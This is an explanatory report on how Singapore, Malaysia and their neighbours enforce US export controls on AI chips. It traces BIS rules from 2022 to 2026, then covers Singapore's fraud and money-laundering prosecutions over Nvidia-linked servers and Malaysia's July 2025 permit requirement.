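# Host-country enforcement of AI chip and compute restrictions in Southeast Asia

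## US chip controls and what a host government can police

The United States restricts who may buy AI chips, the high-performance processors used to train and run artificial intelligence models, and its restrictions still apply after the chips have left the country. Many of these chips are now in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and neighbouring countries, where local law governs and US officials have no police powers. The host government is the government of the country where the data centre or shipment is located. Host-country enforcement means what that government does, or declines to do, when someone sends the chips on to a forbidden buyer or when a Chinese company rents computing power on its territory.

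The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains why the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, restricts advanced AI chips. BIS expected advanced AI to speed up military planning, help with cyber attacks and mass surveillance, and make chemical and biological weapons easier to develop. Training the most advanced models takes large clusters of advanced chips, so BIS concluded that it could influence who builds such models by controlling where the chips go. That reasoning gives the US government an interest in servers in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore.

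### How US law follows a chip abroad

US export controls apply well beyond the US border. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, cover "All U.S. origin items wherever located", according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. They also cover some foreign-made goods. A foreign-built server generally falls under the EAR if controlled American components make up more than 25% of its value (10% for a few embargoed destinations, and any amount for certain goods). A chip from a foreign factory falls under the EAR if it is the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, which matters because factories in Taiwan make many of the leading American-designed chips. Whether an item covered by the EAR needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use.

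A supplier selling AI servers to a buyer in Southeast Asia first works out whether the sale needs a BIS licence. To do that, it has to know the end user, the company that will use the chips rather than a reseller, so it asks the buyer for a declaration. BIS advice of May 2025, summarised in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*, included getting written attestations about the end user from data centres. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reminded companies that they may not proceed when they know a violation will occur, and may not "self-blind" (deliberately avoid learning relevant facts) to avoid a licence requirement.

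The controls still apply to the goods after delivery. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defined a re-export as an actual shipment or transmission of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. Transferring the item to a new user or putting it to a new use within the same country is an "in-country transfer". Either step can require a new US licence, even when no American is involved.

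Two further controls depend on who the recipient is. One is the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom nobody may send controlled items without a licence. In October 2023, for example, BIS added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Chip factories would then need a licence before sending them chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. BIS can also list a foreign company that has broken no US rule, if it judges that the company is acting against US security interests.

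The headquarters test applies to every company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The company does not have to be named on any list. A subsidiary with a Singapore address, Singaporean directors and a Singapore bank account still counts as Chinese under the test if its ultimate parent is headquartered in Shanghai. Crowell & Moring advises exporters that the test calls for tracing customers' ultimate beneficial owners, wherever the customers operate. A customs officer could not trace that ownership from a shipping label.

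BIS can refuse a company a licence, seek penalties against it or put it on the Entity List. A listing could ruin a business that depends on American chips. But complying with the US regulations does not relieve a company of its obligations under foreign law, and the regulations say that BIS officials working abroad are to act consistently with the host country's laws as far as possible. The United States needs Malaysia's cooperation to search a data centre in Johor or arrest its manager.

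### The rules from October 2022 to mid-2026

BIS imposed the first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, aimed at China and Macau. The rule in BIS (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, extended the chip licence requirement to destinations in US country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in two groups of closer partners. It also introduced the headquarters test. BIS would review licence applications for sales to China with a presumption of denial, and those for most other listed destinations with a presumption of approval.

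Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand stayed outside the widened list. BIS did not add them by name until November 2026, in a rule that also created a licence requirement for remote access, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In the three years between, a Malaysian-owned company in Johor could in practice buy AI chips without a US licence, while a Chinese-owned company next door could not. The controls therefore depended heavily on who owned the buyer and on buyers stating their ownership honestly.

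The rules were also hard to follow. One commenter told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 controls, and that many small firms and even large foreign multinationals would not know whether they were complying. BIS disagreed, but it simplified the chip definitions and added five new "red flags" (warning signs) for exporters to look for. The commenter was probably right about firms like a Kuala Lumpur reseller with no export-control lawyer on staff.

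In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for advanced AI chips going to any end user in any country. Reviewers would weigh the sensitivity of the destination, the quantity of computing power and the security measures that the recipient accepted. Eighteen allies and partners got an exception, and other countries faced limits, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Singapore was in the second of the rule's tiers, along with around 150 other countries.

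BIS gave two reasons for applying its controls worldwide that bear on host governments. It cited credible public reporting that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries, in a range of countries without controls, to buy restricted chips. It also held that some risk of theft or diversion remains even when the destination is a US ally with a robust export-control system. (Diversion is delivery of a controlled item to a user or place other than the one the parties declared or BIS authorised.) As of January 2025, therefore, BIS was unwilling to base the policy on host-country enforcement, even where that enforcement was good.

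The Diffusion Rule never operated in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the announcement's legal effect in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Commerce had announced a rescission in the web version of its press release but the initiation of one in the PDF, and it told GAO that it had only begun the process. GAO therefore found that the rule remained legally in effect, though unenforced, and that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

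BIS did not formally rescind most of the Diffusion Rule until November 2026. For the year and a half before that, a Southeast Asian government that wanted to help enforce US rules would have had to choose between following the Code of Federal Regulations, which still contained a worldwide licence requirement, and following what US officials were doing in practice.

The next change loosened the controls on China itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to ship certain chips from the United States to users in China or Macau. The policy covers chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The two technical limits are a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is the US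 measure of a chip's computing power, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. For example, a chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000.

The conditions require an independent US laboratory to test samples from every shipment. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. The receiving company must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

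BIS kept the presumption of denial for re-exports to China and for sales to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. Oddly, a Chinese firm seeking H200s for use in Shanghai could get a case-by-case review, while its Malaysian subsidiary would face a presumption of denial. The policy gave Chinese companies some reason to prefer chips at home, but it did not make renting from someone else's data centre abroad any less appealing.

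The last step before the November rule was a clarification from BIS. The Diffusion Rule had moved part of the 2023 headquarters test into a different section of the regulations, so when BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, some exporters wondered whether that part of the test had lapsed too. More than a year later, on 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it had not, and that exporters still needed a licence for sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere outside the United States. The January rule had already suggested this, since its presumption of denial would make little sense if no licence were required. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) later confirmed that the guidance also covered servers and other products containing the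 chips.

As its one concession, the May guidance allowed bona fide data-centre operators to continue using, storing and servicing chips they already had "until further notice", provided their activities otherwise complied with the regulations.

### Exports, false statements and remote use

A host government that wanted to help enforce these rules could police chips leaving its territory, false statements about who will use them, or remote use of chips that never move. Each requires different powers and evidence.

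The familiar case is chips leaving the territory, where customs officers can inspect both the shipments and their paperwork. The volume of trade makes this difficult. Transshipment, the movement of goods through a country on the way to their final destination, is ordinary and lawful, and Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told parliament that the country's trade is three times its GDP. Officers also need a local law that makes the export an offence, because an export that violates US rules may be legal in the country it leaves from.

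Invoices are of little help in locating AI chips. *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Oral Reply to Supplementary Question* (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) addressed Nvidia's booking of 22% of its sales to entities with operations in Singapore. Only about 1% physically arrived there. A company can properly bill through one country and deliver to another, so the government with jurisdiction over the sales contract often has no jurisdiction over the servers.

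A host government can prosecute false statements to suppliers under ordinary criminal law, without a chip law. A buyer may have committed fraud if it told a supplier that servers were for its own use in one country but intended from the start to pass them to someone else. Investigators can work from emails, contracts and bank records, even after the servers are gone. But prosecutors must show that someone said something untrue, which is hard if the buyer declared only that the chips were "for cloud services".

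Both kinds of policing can miss remote use, in which someone uses chips over a network without possessing them. Suppose that in early 2026 a Malaysian-owned company builds a data centre in Johor and orders 2,000 AI chips. It tells the supplier, truthfully, that it will install them there and rent out computing time. The company has no Chinese parent, so the headquarters test does not apply, and BIS is not enforcing a licence requirement for Malaysia. Some months after the chips arrive, an AI developer in Beijing rents half of them for ninety days. Its engineers log in from Beijing, upload their data, train a language model, download it and end the contract.

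The Beijing developer trained its model on chips that US controls were meant to keep from it. Data crossed the border in both directions, but the chips stayed at the site. An inspector visiting on any day of the lease would have found all 2,000 chips at the location listed in the import papers, and every statement made to the supplier would still have been true.

Small changes to the facts would raise different legal issues. If the operator trucked 500 of the servers to a port and shipped them to China, that would be a re-export. If it had promised the supplier that it would serve only Malaysian banks while already negotiating with Beijing, authorities could investigate the promise as a false statement. If the operator were a subsidiary of the Beijing developer, the original sale would have needed a US licence, though it might not have broken any Malaysian law.

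Before November 2026, it was unclear how US law treated the original version. In its May 2025 policy statement, BIS warned that supplying chips to a foreign data centre to train models for Chinese companies could need a licence, as could a later change of use or user there. But the requirement depended on knowledge that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A supplier who believed that the Beijing developer was building a shopping assistant would not obviously have had that knowledge. BIS took a stricter view of some past arrangements when it issued the November rule, and Morrison Foerster called BIS's assertions on this point "contestable".

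To police remote use, a host government would need powers that customs and fraud officers do not ordinarily have. It would have to require data-centre operators to identify their customers and those customers' owners, and to keep records and show them to inspectors. Even a complete customer list would not show what a customer was computing.

### What a host government owes

No general rule of international law requires a country to enforce another country's export controls. Governments in the region distinguish between measures that bind them, measures they have chosen to adopt with other states, and measures that one state has adopted alone.

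The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* requires that all states "shall take and enforce effective measures" against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery. These measures include controls on export, transit, transshipment, re-export and end users, with penalties for violations. A government in Southeast Asia therefore cannot lawfully decline to have an export-control system, but it has wide freedom to decide what the system covers. Neither the resolution nor the committee that oversees it prescribes a list of goods, as a WTO (World Trade Organization) publication pointed out, so each state picks its own. The resolution does not require states to include AI chips. UN sanctions on particular countries and persons also bind members and take effect through domestic law. In Singapore, this is mainly the United Nations Act 2001, as the law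 firm Rajah & Tann noted in *Singapore Issues Advisory on Export Controls on Advanced Semiconductor and AI Technologies*.

Groups of governments draw up multilateral control lists of goods they agree are sensitive. Balakrishnan named three such groups: the Wassenaar Arrangement, for conventional arms and goods with both civil and military uses; the Australia Group, for chemical and biological materials; and the Missile Technology Control Regime. Singapore implements their lists through its Strategic Goods (Control) Act. A company that ships a listed item without a permit breaks Singapore law, regardless of whether the US government objects to the shipment.

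The US restrictions on AI chips belong to neither group. Singapore's second trade and industry minister, Tan See Leng, cited them as an example of a unilateral control. In the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls* (2025), he told parliament that Singapore has no legal obligation to enforce such measures, though it expects companies to take account of those that apply to them. Balakrishnan argued that any of about 200 countries can announce its own controls, and Singapore cannot be the enforcement arm of all of them. This is a good argument for a small trading state that wants, as he put it, to say the same thing in Beijing and Washington, because if Singapore accepted a duty to enforce US controls, it would find it hard to refuse China the same.

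Malaysia's home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, told a visiting US Treasury delegation in May 2024 that Malaysia recognises only UN Security Council sanctions, not those of individual countries, according to The Star's *Malaysia only recognises sanctions imposed by UN Security Council, says Saifuddin* (2024).

Even without a duty to act, a government can impose its own control that matches the American one. It can do so under a catch-all power, which covers unlisted goods when their use or user raises concern. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring its own permit for exports of US AI chips, before it had decided whether to add them to its list of strategic items, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). A government can also share information, and Tan said that Singapore Customs helps foreign investigators where the law permits.

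Self-interest pushes Singapore in the same direction. Balakrishnan acknowledged that Singapore needs high-end AI chips, does not make them, and therefore has to watch the export rules of the countries that do. Jamus Lim, the opposition member whose question he was answering, warned that the size of Nvidia's Singapore billings would invite commercial action from the United States. These incentives can weaken or reverse when a government's interests change, and the United States has no treaty to invoke if they do.

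Singapore has since kept to its position. In April 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the government was investigating local companies over a March US indictment about the alleged diversion of AI technology to China. The home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, replied that US authorities had not approached Singapore with information about Singaporean involvement, and that Singapore investigates and takes enforcement action only over breaches of its own laws (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls*, 2026). Singapore's police can still act in some such cases, because a company that lies to its supplier in Singapore can commit an offence there whether or not Singapore recognises the US rule that gave it a reason to lie.

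## Singapore's fraud prosecutions over AI servers sent to Malaysia

Between February 2025 and November 2026, prosecutors in Singapore charged five people and six companies over purchases of servers that probably contained Nvidia AI chips. They allege that buyers lied to the server makers Dell, Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) and Asus about who would use the machines. The charges are unproven, and Alan Wei Zhaolun, chief executive of the group of companies at the centre of the case, intends to contest all the charges against him.

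### From the tip-off to the first charges

The case began with an anonymous tip that companies were exporting servers to Malaysia, possibly with Nvidia chips inside and possibly bound for somewhere else. In March 2025, the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said the tip had not come from a foreign government (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026). He called the investigation independent and rejected speculation linking it to evasion of US export controls (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam, Minister for Home Affairs*, 2025).

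The timing encouraged that speculation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released an AI assistant that shook US technology stocks, and US officials were looking into whether it had obtained restricted chips through Singapore and other countries. US lawmakers had singled out Singapore in a letter calling for strict licensing requirements for countries that would not crack down on shipments to China. Singapore may well have opened the investigation without a foreign request but with US concerns in mind.

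On 26 February 2025, police and Singapore Customs raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and seized paper and electronic records, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Police were by then investigating 22 individuals and companies. The next day prosecutors charged three men with fraud. Two were Singaporeans who worked for Aperia International, a Singapore technology company, Wei as chief executive and Aaron Woon Guo Jie as head of sales. The third, Li Ming, a Chinese national, allegedly controlled another Singapore company, Luxuriate Your Life.

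On 6 March, prosecutors amended the first charge against Wei and Woon to name Dell as the supplier and added a second over Supermicro. The two men allegedly assured the suppliers that nobody "other than the authorised ultimate consignee of end users" would receive the servers, according to charge sheets quoted in Reuters' *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*. Prosecutors also charged Li that day under the Computer Misuse Act over access to a bank account. Li already faced a charge of falsely telling Supermicro in 2023 that Luxuriate Your Life would be the end user.

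The investigation was still at an early stage. *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* (Nadine Chua, 2025) reported that investigators had seized 42 phones and computers, asked banks for statements and sought help from police in other countries. Li's lawyer objected to a further eight days in custody, arguing that the extension was only for the convenience of the Commercial Affairs Department, the police unit for financial crime. The judge disagreed and granted the extension.

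On 13 March prosecutors told the court that the case involved transactions worth US$390 million, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). This figure is the total value of the deals, not what the defendants allegedly earned or what the suppliers lost. The three men could then apply for release on bail of up to S$1 million, according to The Straits Times' *Up to 1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud* (2025).

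### The charges of 2026

More than a year later, on 2 April 2026, prosecutors charged a fourth person, Aperia International's chief financial officer Jenny Lim, with conspiring with Wei and Woon to defraud the Singapore branch of Dell Global B.V. between November 2023 and February 2025. The three allegedly passed off Aperia International as the servers' end user, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). The court set Lim's bail at S$350,000 and scheduled a pre-trial conference for 22 May, alongside the other defendants' proceedings, according to The Online Citizen's *Fourth individual charged in Singapore over fraud conspiracy linked to Nvidia chips* (2026).

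In July, the Singapore Police Force announced further fraud charges, the first money-laundering charges and the first charges against companies in *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). Asus joined Dell and Supermicro as an alleged victim. Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech and Aperia Cloud Services (II), which police call the Aperia Group, faced fraud charges because Wei, Woon and Lim had allegedly made the false statements as their key officers. The fourth company charged was Luxuriate Your Life.

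Police also barred the disposal of a house worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million in bank accounts. Wei allegedly bought the house between July and October 2024, partly with S$38 million in criminal proceeds. Adding the sums that allegedly reached the bank accounts of Wei, Woon and Lim brings the alleged personal benefits to about S$43 million, if the amounts don't overlap.

Prosecutors filed the new charges against Wei and the Aperia companies on 6 July. According to Alkhatib (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, Wei's lawyers, who also act for the companies, said their clients would contest everything. The lawyers asked the authorities to consider "regulatory flux" and described the deals as commercial transactions that had to comply with the rules of several countries.

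The fifth defendant, Shi Bingzhe, a 34-year-old Chinese national, was a director of one Singapore company, Superphi, and chief operating officer of another, NJ Global Financial. The two companies allegedly bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. Luke Boult (2026), in *Singapore Executive Faces Money Laundering Charges in Nvidia-Linked Case*, put the purchases at more than US$100 million, or more than US$109,000 a server. The prosecutors' US$390 million figure may include some of these servers, so adding the two sums could count them twice.

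News reports disagreed about the date and nature of these last charges. An early report, Claudia Tan's *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (2026), gave the date as 12 November and said the 41 charges included one for acquiring the benefits of criminal conduct, but did not explain the other forty. AsiaOne described Shi as charged with money laundering in one sentence and with consenting to fraud in the next. The Singapore Police Force's release, *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026), is dated 13 November. The Star's *Singapore court hands Chinese national 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips* (2026) also gave 13 November and reported that all 41 charges were for acquiring the benefits of criminal conduct.

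Prosecutors charged Shi on 13 November with 41 counts of money laundering and none of fraud. Shi allegedly consented to money-laundering offences by two companies, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). The fraud mentioned in the headlines is Aperia International's alleged fraud on its suppliers.

The charges now stand as follows.

| Defendant | Position at the time, according to police | Charges |
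|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei | Chief executive, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 3 of money laundering |
| Aaron Woon | Head of sales, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Li Ming | Controller, Luxuriate Your Life | 2 of fraud, 1 of fraudulent trading, 1 of abetting computer misuse, 1 of abetting a director's breach of duty |
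| Shi Bingzhe | Director, Superphi; chief operating officer, NJ Global Financial | 41 of money laundering |
| Aperia International | | 5 of fraud |
| Aperia Cloud Services (II) | | 2 of fraud |
| A-Speed Infotech | | 1 of fraud |
| Luxuriate Your Life | | 2 of fraud |
| Superphi | | 6 of money laundering |
| NJ Global Financial | | 35 of money laundering |

The case is still at the pre-trial stage, 21 months after the first charges. The court scheduled pre-trial conferences for Wei and the Aperia companies on 14 August 2026. Shi, Superphi and NJ Global are due back in court on 4 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026).

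### Where the servers went

Preliminary investigations found that Dell and Supermicro had supplied servers to companies based in Singapore, which then exported them to Malaysia (Chua, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). Shanmugam said the servers probably contained items subject to US export controls.

Nobody has publicly established whether Malaysia was the servers' final destination. In March 2025 Shanmugam said that investigators were trying to find out, and that Singapore had asked the Malaysian and US authorities for information. The answer was still unclear a year later, when prosecutors charged Lim, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud* (2026).

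The latest official account is the Ministry of Home Affairs' statement *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that police began investigating in the same month. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market, and police were investigating whether they had then gone elsewhere. Because the statement is about Megaspeed, it may not apply to every server that Aperia bought.

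According to the same statement, Singapore police could not rely on what companies had declared in Singapore and needed records from the places where the servers came from and ended up. By Singapore's account, Supermicro, an American company and an alleged victim in the Aperia case, had provided "limited cooperation", and repeated requests to US authorities for help with the company had produced little. The lack of help is awkward for both governments because the United States wants Singapore to stop diversion.

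The announced charges do not accuse anyone of supplying DeepSeek, though its name appears in much of the press coverage. Nvidia said it had no reason to believe DeepSeek had obtained export-controlled products from Singapore, but Nvidia has an obvious interest in that being true. The police statements of April and July 2026 describe false statements to suppliers and the proceeds, and do not mention Nvidia, China, Malaysia or export controls.

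The authorities also have not announced which chips were in the servers. AI servers commonly have eight AI chips each, and if all 917 servers in the November charges did, they would have held 7,336 chips. That would be a substantial cluster if one company had used them together, but the servers could also have gone to many users. The police have announced seizures of documents, phones, computers, money and property, but not the recovery of any servers.

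### What prosecutors must prove

Prosecutors can win the case without answering most of those questions, because the alleged crime was complete before the servers were moved. A buyer that names itself as the end user while planning to pass the servers on may get equipment that the supplier would not have provided without a US licence. Singapore's prosecutors treat the supplier as the victim of that lie. The US government is not a party to the case, though its rule gave the supplier a reason to ask who the end user was.

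The offence is fraud by false representation, under section 424B of Singapore's Penal Code. A person commits it by making a false representation "fraudulently or dishonestly", according to the text reproduced in Lawplayer's *Penal Code 1871 s 424B*. The section also covers dishonestly failing to disclose information that a person has a legal duty to disclose, and abusing certain positions of trust. Each charge carries up to 20 years in prison, a fine or both for an individual, and only a fine for a company.

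For the Dell charges, prosecutors must identify what someone at Aperia told Dell, presumably in an email, an order form or an end-user declaration, and show that it was false. A statement that Aperia "would be" the end user is about the future, so the issue is what Aperia intended at the time. Contracts or messages showing that Aperia already had a buyer would be strong evidence, much stronger than a decision to sell the servers six months later, after a customer had cancelled.

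Prosecutors must also prove dishonesty or fraud. Because they accuse Wei, Woon and Lim of conspiracy, they must prove an agreement among the three as well. Dishonesty may be harder to prove here than in an ordinary fraud, in which the victim loses money, because Dell may have received its full price. Prosecutors could respond that the buyers got servers they had no right to obtain on those terms and exposed Dell to trouble with US regulators.

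Section 424B is attractive to prosecutors because it leaves them less to prove. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of Section 424B of the Penal Code* (2023) explained that, unlike the older offence of cheating, the section does not require proof that anyone was deceived. Parliament had in mind schemes such as the rigging of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, in which banks submitted false figures but it was hard to identify who had relied on them. In a server case, the defence therefore gains little by arguing that a salesperson at Dell had guessed the truth or did not care. Prosecutors also do not need to show that the false statement was material.

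Prosecutors could therefore win without tracing any server to China, identifying the chips inside or proving a breach of US export law. They would still have to show that the declared end user was false, and evidence of where the servers went would help with that.

The section came into force on 28 July 2023, and the earliest statements in the case date from November 2023. If the same people had made them that June, prosecutors would have had to charge a different offence, probably cheating, and prove that a supplier was deceived.

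Wei's lawyers have not set out their defence in detail, but the phrase "regulatory flux" suggests they may argue that he misunderstood US rules on AI chips, which changed repeatedly between 2023 and 2025. That alone would not excuse a false answer to a factual question, since a person can be confused about licences and still know who will receive the servers. The argument would be stronger if the term "end user" was unclear. A cloud company that buys servers, keeps them and rents out computing time might honestly call itself the end user, while a US official might apply the term only to the customer renting that time. The ministry said section 424B does not cover genuine business mistakes or contractual disputes without fraud or dishonesty.

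The November charges would make that defence difficult, at least for the servers they concern. If Aperia International sold 917 servers to two other companies, it could hardly have been their end user under either meaning of the term. The sales began in May 2024, midway through the period of the alleged false statements. Aperia could still argue that it meant to keep the servers when it ordered them, but 41 transactions in ten months make that less believable.

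The charges against Li have a slightly different basis. In November 2023, Li allegedly told Supermicro that he worked for Luxuriate Your Life and that the company planned to keep the servers and rent them out. Police say both statements were false. Li also faces a charge of fraudulent trading, for allegedly knowingly taking part in running the company for a fraudulent purpose. That charge carries up to seven years in prison.

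### The money-laundering charges

The money-laundering charges come under section 54 of the Corruption, Drug Trafficking and Other Serious Crimes (Confiscation of Benefits) Act 1992, which makes it an offence to acquire or convert property that represents the benefits of criminal conduct. An individual can receive up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to S$500,000 or both on each charge.

Prosecutors are using the law in a familiar way against the Aperia officers. The alleged fraud produced money, some of which reached the personal accounts of Lim, Woon and Wei, and some of which went toward Wei's house. These charges give the state a way to seize the profits. A fraud conviction might put a seller of servers in prison, but the prospect of losing a S$55 million house may deter others more, given how profitable the trade seems to have been.

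The charges against Shi, Superphi and NJ Global go further, because the alleged proceeds of crime are the servers themselves. If Aperia International obtained the servers by lying to its suppliers, a company that acquires them with reasonable grounds to believe this commits a separate offence, even if it had no contact with Dell. An officer who consents to the acquisition can also be liable. EconoTimes reports six counts against Superphi and 35 against NJ Global, which add up to Shi's 41, one for each transaction.

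The laundering charge matters for enforcement because diversion usually involves several companies. A fraud charge applies only to the people behind the statement to the supplier, who could be the owners of a shell company with no assets. The laundering charge can apply to the next buyer, and perhaps the one after that, if prosecutors can show what each had reason to believe. It also makes wilful ignorance riskier, since "reasonable grounds to believe" is easier to prove than actual knowledge.

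A company can be fined up to S$1 million per count, or double the alleged benefits if that is more. If a court valued the servers at the purchase price Boult reported, the combined maximum for Superphi and NJ Global would exceed US$200 million, which the two private companies might not be able to pay.

All 41 counts depend on the earlier fraud. If a court found that Aperia had told its suppliers the truth, or had made an honest mistake, the servers would no longer be the benefits of that crime. Shi could also accept that Aperia had lied but deny having had any reason to suspect it. Buying servers from a reseller is ordinary, so prosecutors will need evidence beyond the purchase itself, such as messages about the suppliers' conditions or unusual payment or delivery arrangements.

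### Why prosecutors used fraud law

Singapore brought fraud charges in the server case rather than charges under its export-control law, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act. Ministers did not compare the two laws in their statements from early 2025, but those statements explain most of the choice. The Act implements multilateral lists, and the US restrictions on AI chips are unilateral. Balakrishnan told parliament on 18 February 2025 that Singapore had no legal duty to enforce unilateral measures, but that "we will enforce the multilateral agreed-upon export control regimes".

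On the same day, Tan See Leng said of unilateral controls that Singapore would investigate any company using "deceptive or dishonest practices to evade export controls that it is subject to", and would act under Singapore law. The raids took place eight days later. On 3 March, Shanmugam took the same approach to the case, saying that false representations in Singapore about the servers' final destination would be an offence under Singapore law. He added that Singapore would support US investigations if the servers contained US-controlled items.

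A charge under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act might have been possible. Some high-performance computers are on the multilateral lists in their own right, and exporting one without a permit can be an offence regardless of the US position. Prosecutors could start a fraud case with the emails, but a case under the Act would have required them to show what was inside each server and that it met the technical definition. In March 2025 the authorities could say only that the servers probably contained controlled chips, and the charge against Li did not identify the items.

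Charging fraud also suits Singapore's diplomacy. Section 424B would also apply if a Chinese manufacturer asked a Singapore buyer to name the end user of equipment because Beijing restricted its export, and the buyer lied. Singapore can therefore truthfully tell China that it punishes dishonesty in its own market, and the United States that it has charged eleven defendants.

The Ministry of Home Affairs restated this position in November 2026. It added that Singapore does not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' export controls "through fraud or dishonest practices".

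Singapore may disapprove of a company that evades US controls without deceiving anyone, but the ministry did not call this a crime. Shanmugam had sounded more confident in March 2025, when he said, "the issue is not with the law. We have the laws." He argued that the difficulty lay in enforcing them when a transaction crosses several borders. He was right about the Aperia case, in which someone allegedly lied, but the law itself is the problem when nobody lies.

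### A buyer who tells the truth

If a Singapore reseller had told Dell in 2024 that its order of 100 AI servers would go through a Malaysian company to a customer in Shanghai, Dell would have had to refuse or apply for a US licence. BIS would probably have denied the licence. In most such cases, honesty would end the deal and leave Singapore with nothing to prosecute. The strongest argument for relying on fraud law is that the threat of 20 years in prison gives buyers a reason to answer honestly, and US law requires the supplier to act on the answer.

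Enforcement through fraud law depends on suppliers asking buyers specific questions and acting on the answers. If a Dell salesperson had read the reseller's honest answer and shipped the servers anyway, the United States could have pursued Dell, but the reseller would have made no false representation. The same problem arises if the supplier asks a vague question, such as "Will you use these servers in your business?", which a reseller can easily answer truthfully.

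Prosecutors might then turn to the part of section 424B that covers failure to disclose. It applies only where the buyer has a legal duty to disclose the information, and Singapore's position on unilateral controls makes it hard to argue that US regulations alone create one. A contract might, because the section draws on Britain's Fraud Act, under which a contract can create a duty of disclosure. A buyer who had agreed to report any change of end user and then dishonestly failed to do so could therefore be at risk of prosecution. A supplier that wanted this protection could write the duty into its terms of sale. The charges that police have described rest on false statements, so the Aperia case may not test the rule on failure to disclose.

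The charges against Li show a wider gap in enforcement through fraud law. If Luxuriate Your Life had kept its servers, as Li allegedly promised Supermicro, it could have installed them in a data centre and rented them to a Chinese AI developer. That would not have been fraud by false representation unless the company had also made false statements about its tenants.

The fraud theory also depends on a link to Singapore. Shanmugam spoke of false representations made within Singapore, and the alleged victim in the first charge against Lim was Dell's Singapore branch. A Malaysian company that ordered directly from a supplier in the United States and took delivery in Johor might not commit any offence that Singapore's police could investigate. Malaysia would then have to rely on its own law, including its July 2025 permit requirement, which applies whether or not an exporter has lied.

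## Malaysia's 2025 permit requirement for US AI chips

Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced the permit requirement on 14 July 2025, effective the same day. Anyone exporting US AI chips from Malaysia or moving them through the country would need a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, Malaysia's export-control law. MITI used an existing power in the Act, so parliament did not have to vote. But as worded, the legal documents behind the announcement may require an exporter to notify MITI only if it suspects a link to weapons of mass destruction, and most buyers of AI chips have no such link.

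### The pressure before July 2025

In March 2025, Shanmugam said that the servers in Singapore's fraud case might have been sent on from Malaysia. Tengku Zafrul Aziz, then Malaysia's investment minister, said local investigators had found no evidence that the servers reached the data centre that had supposedly bought them, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips*. The servers could have gone to another site in Malaysia, left the country or never entered it. Malaysia did not license imports of AI chips, so investigators had no licence records to check.

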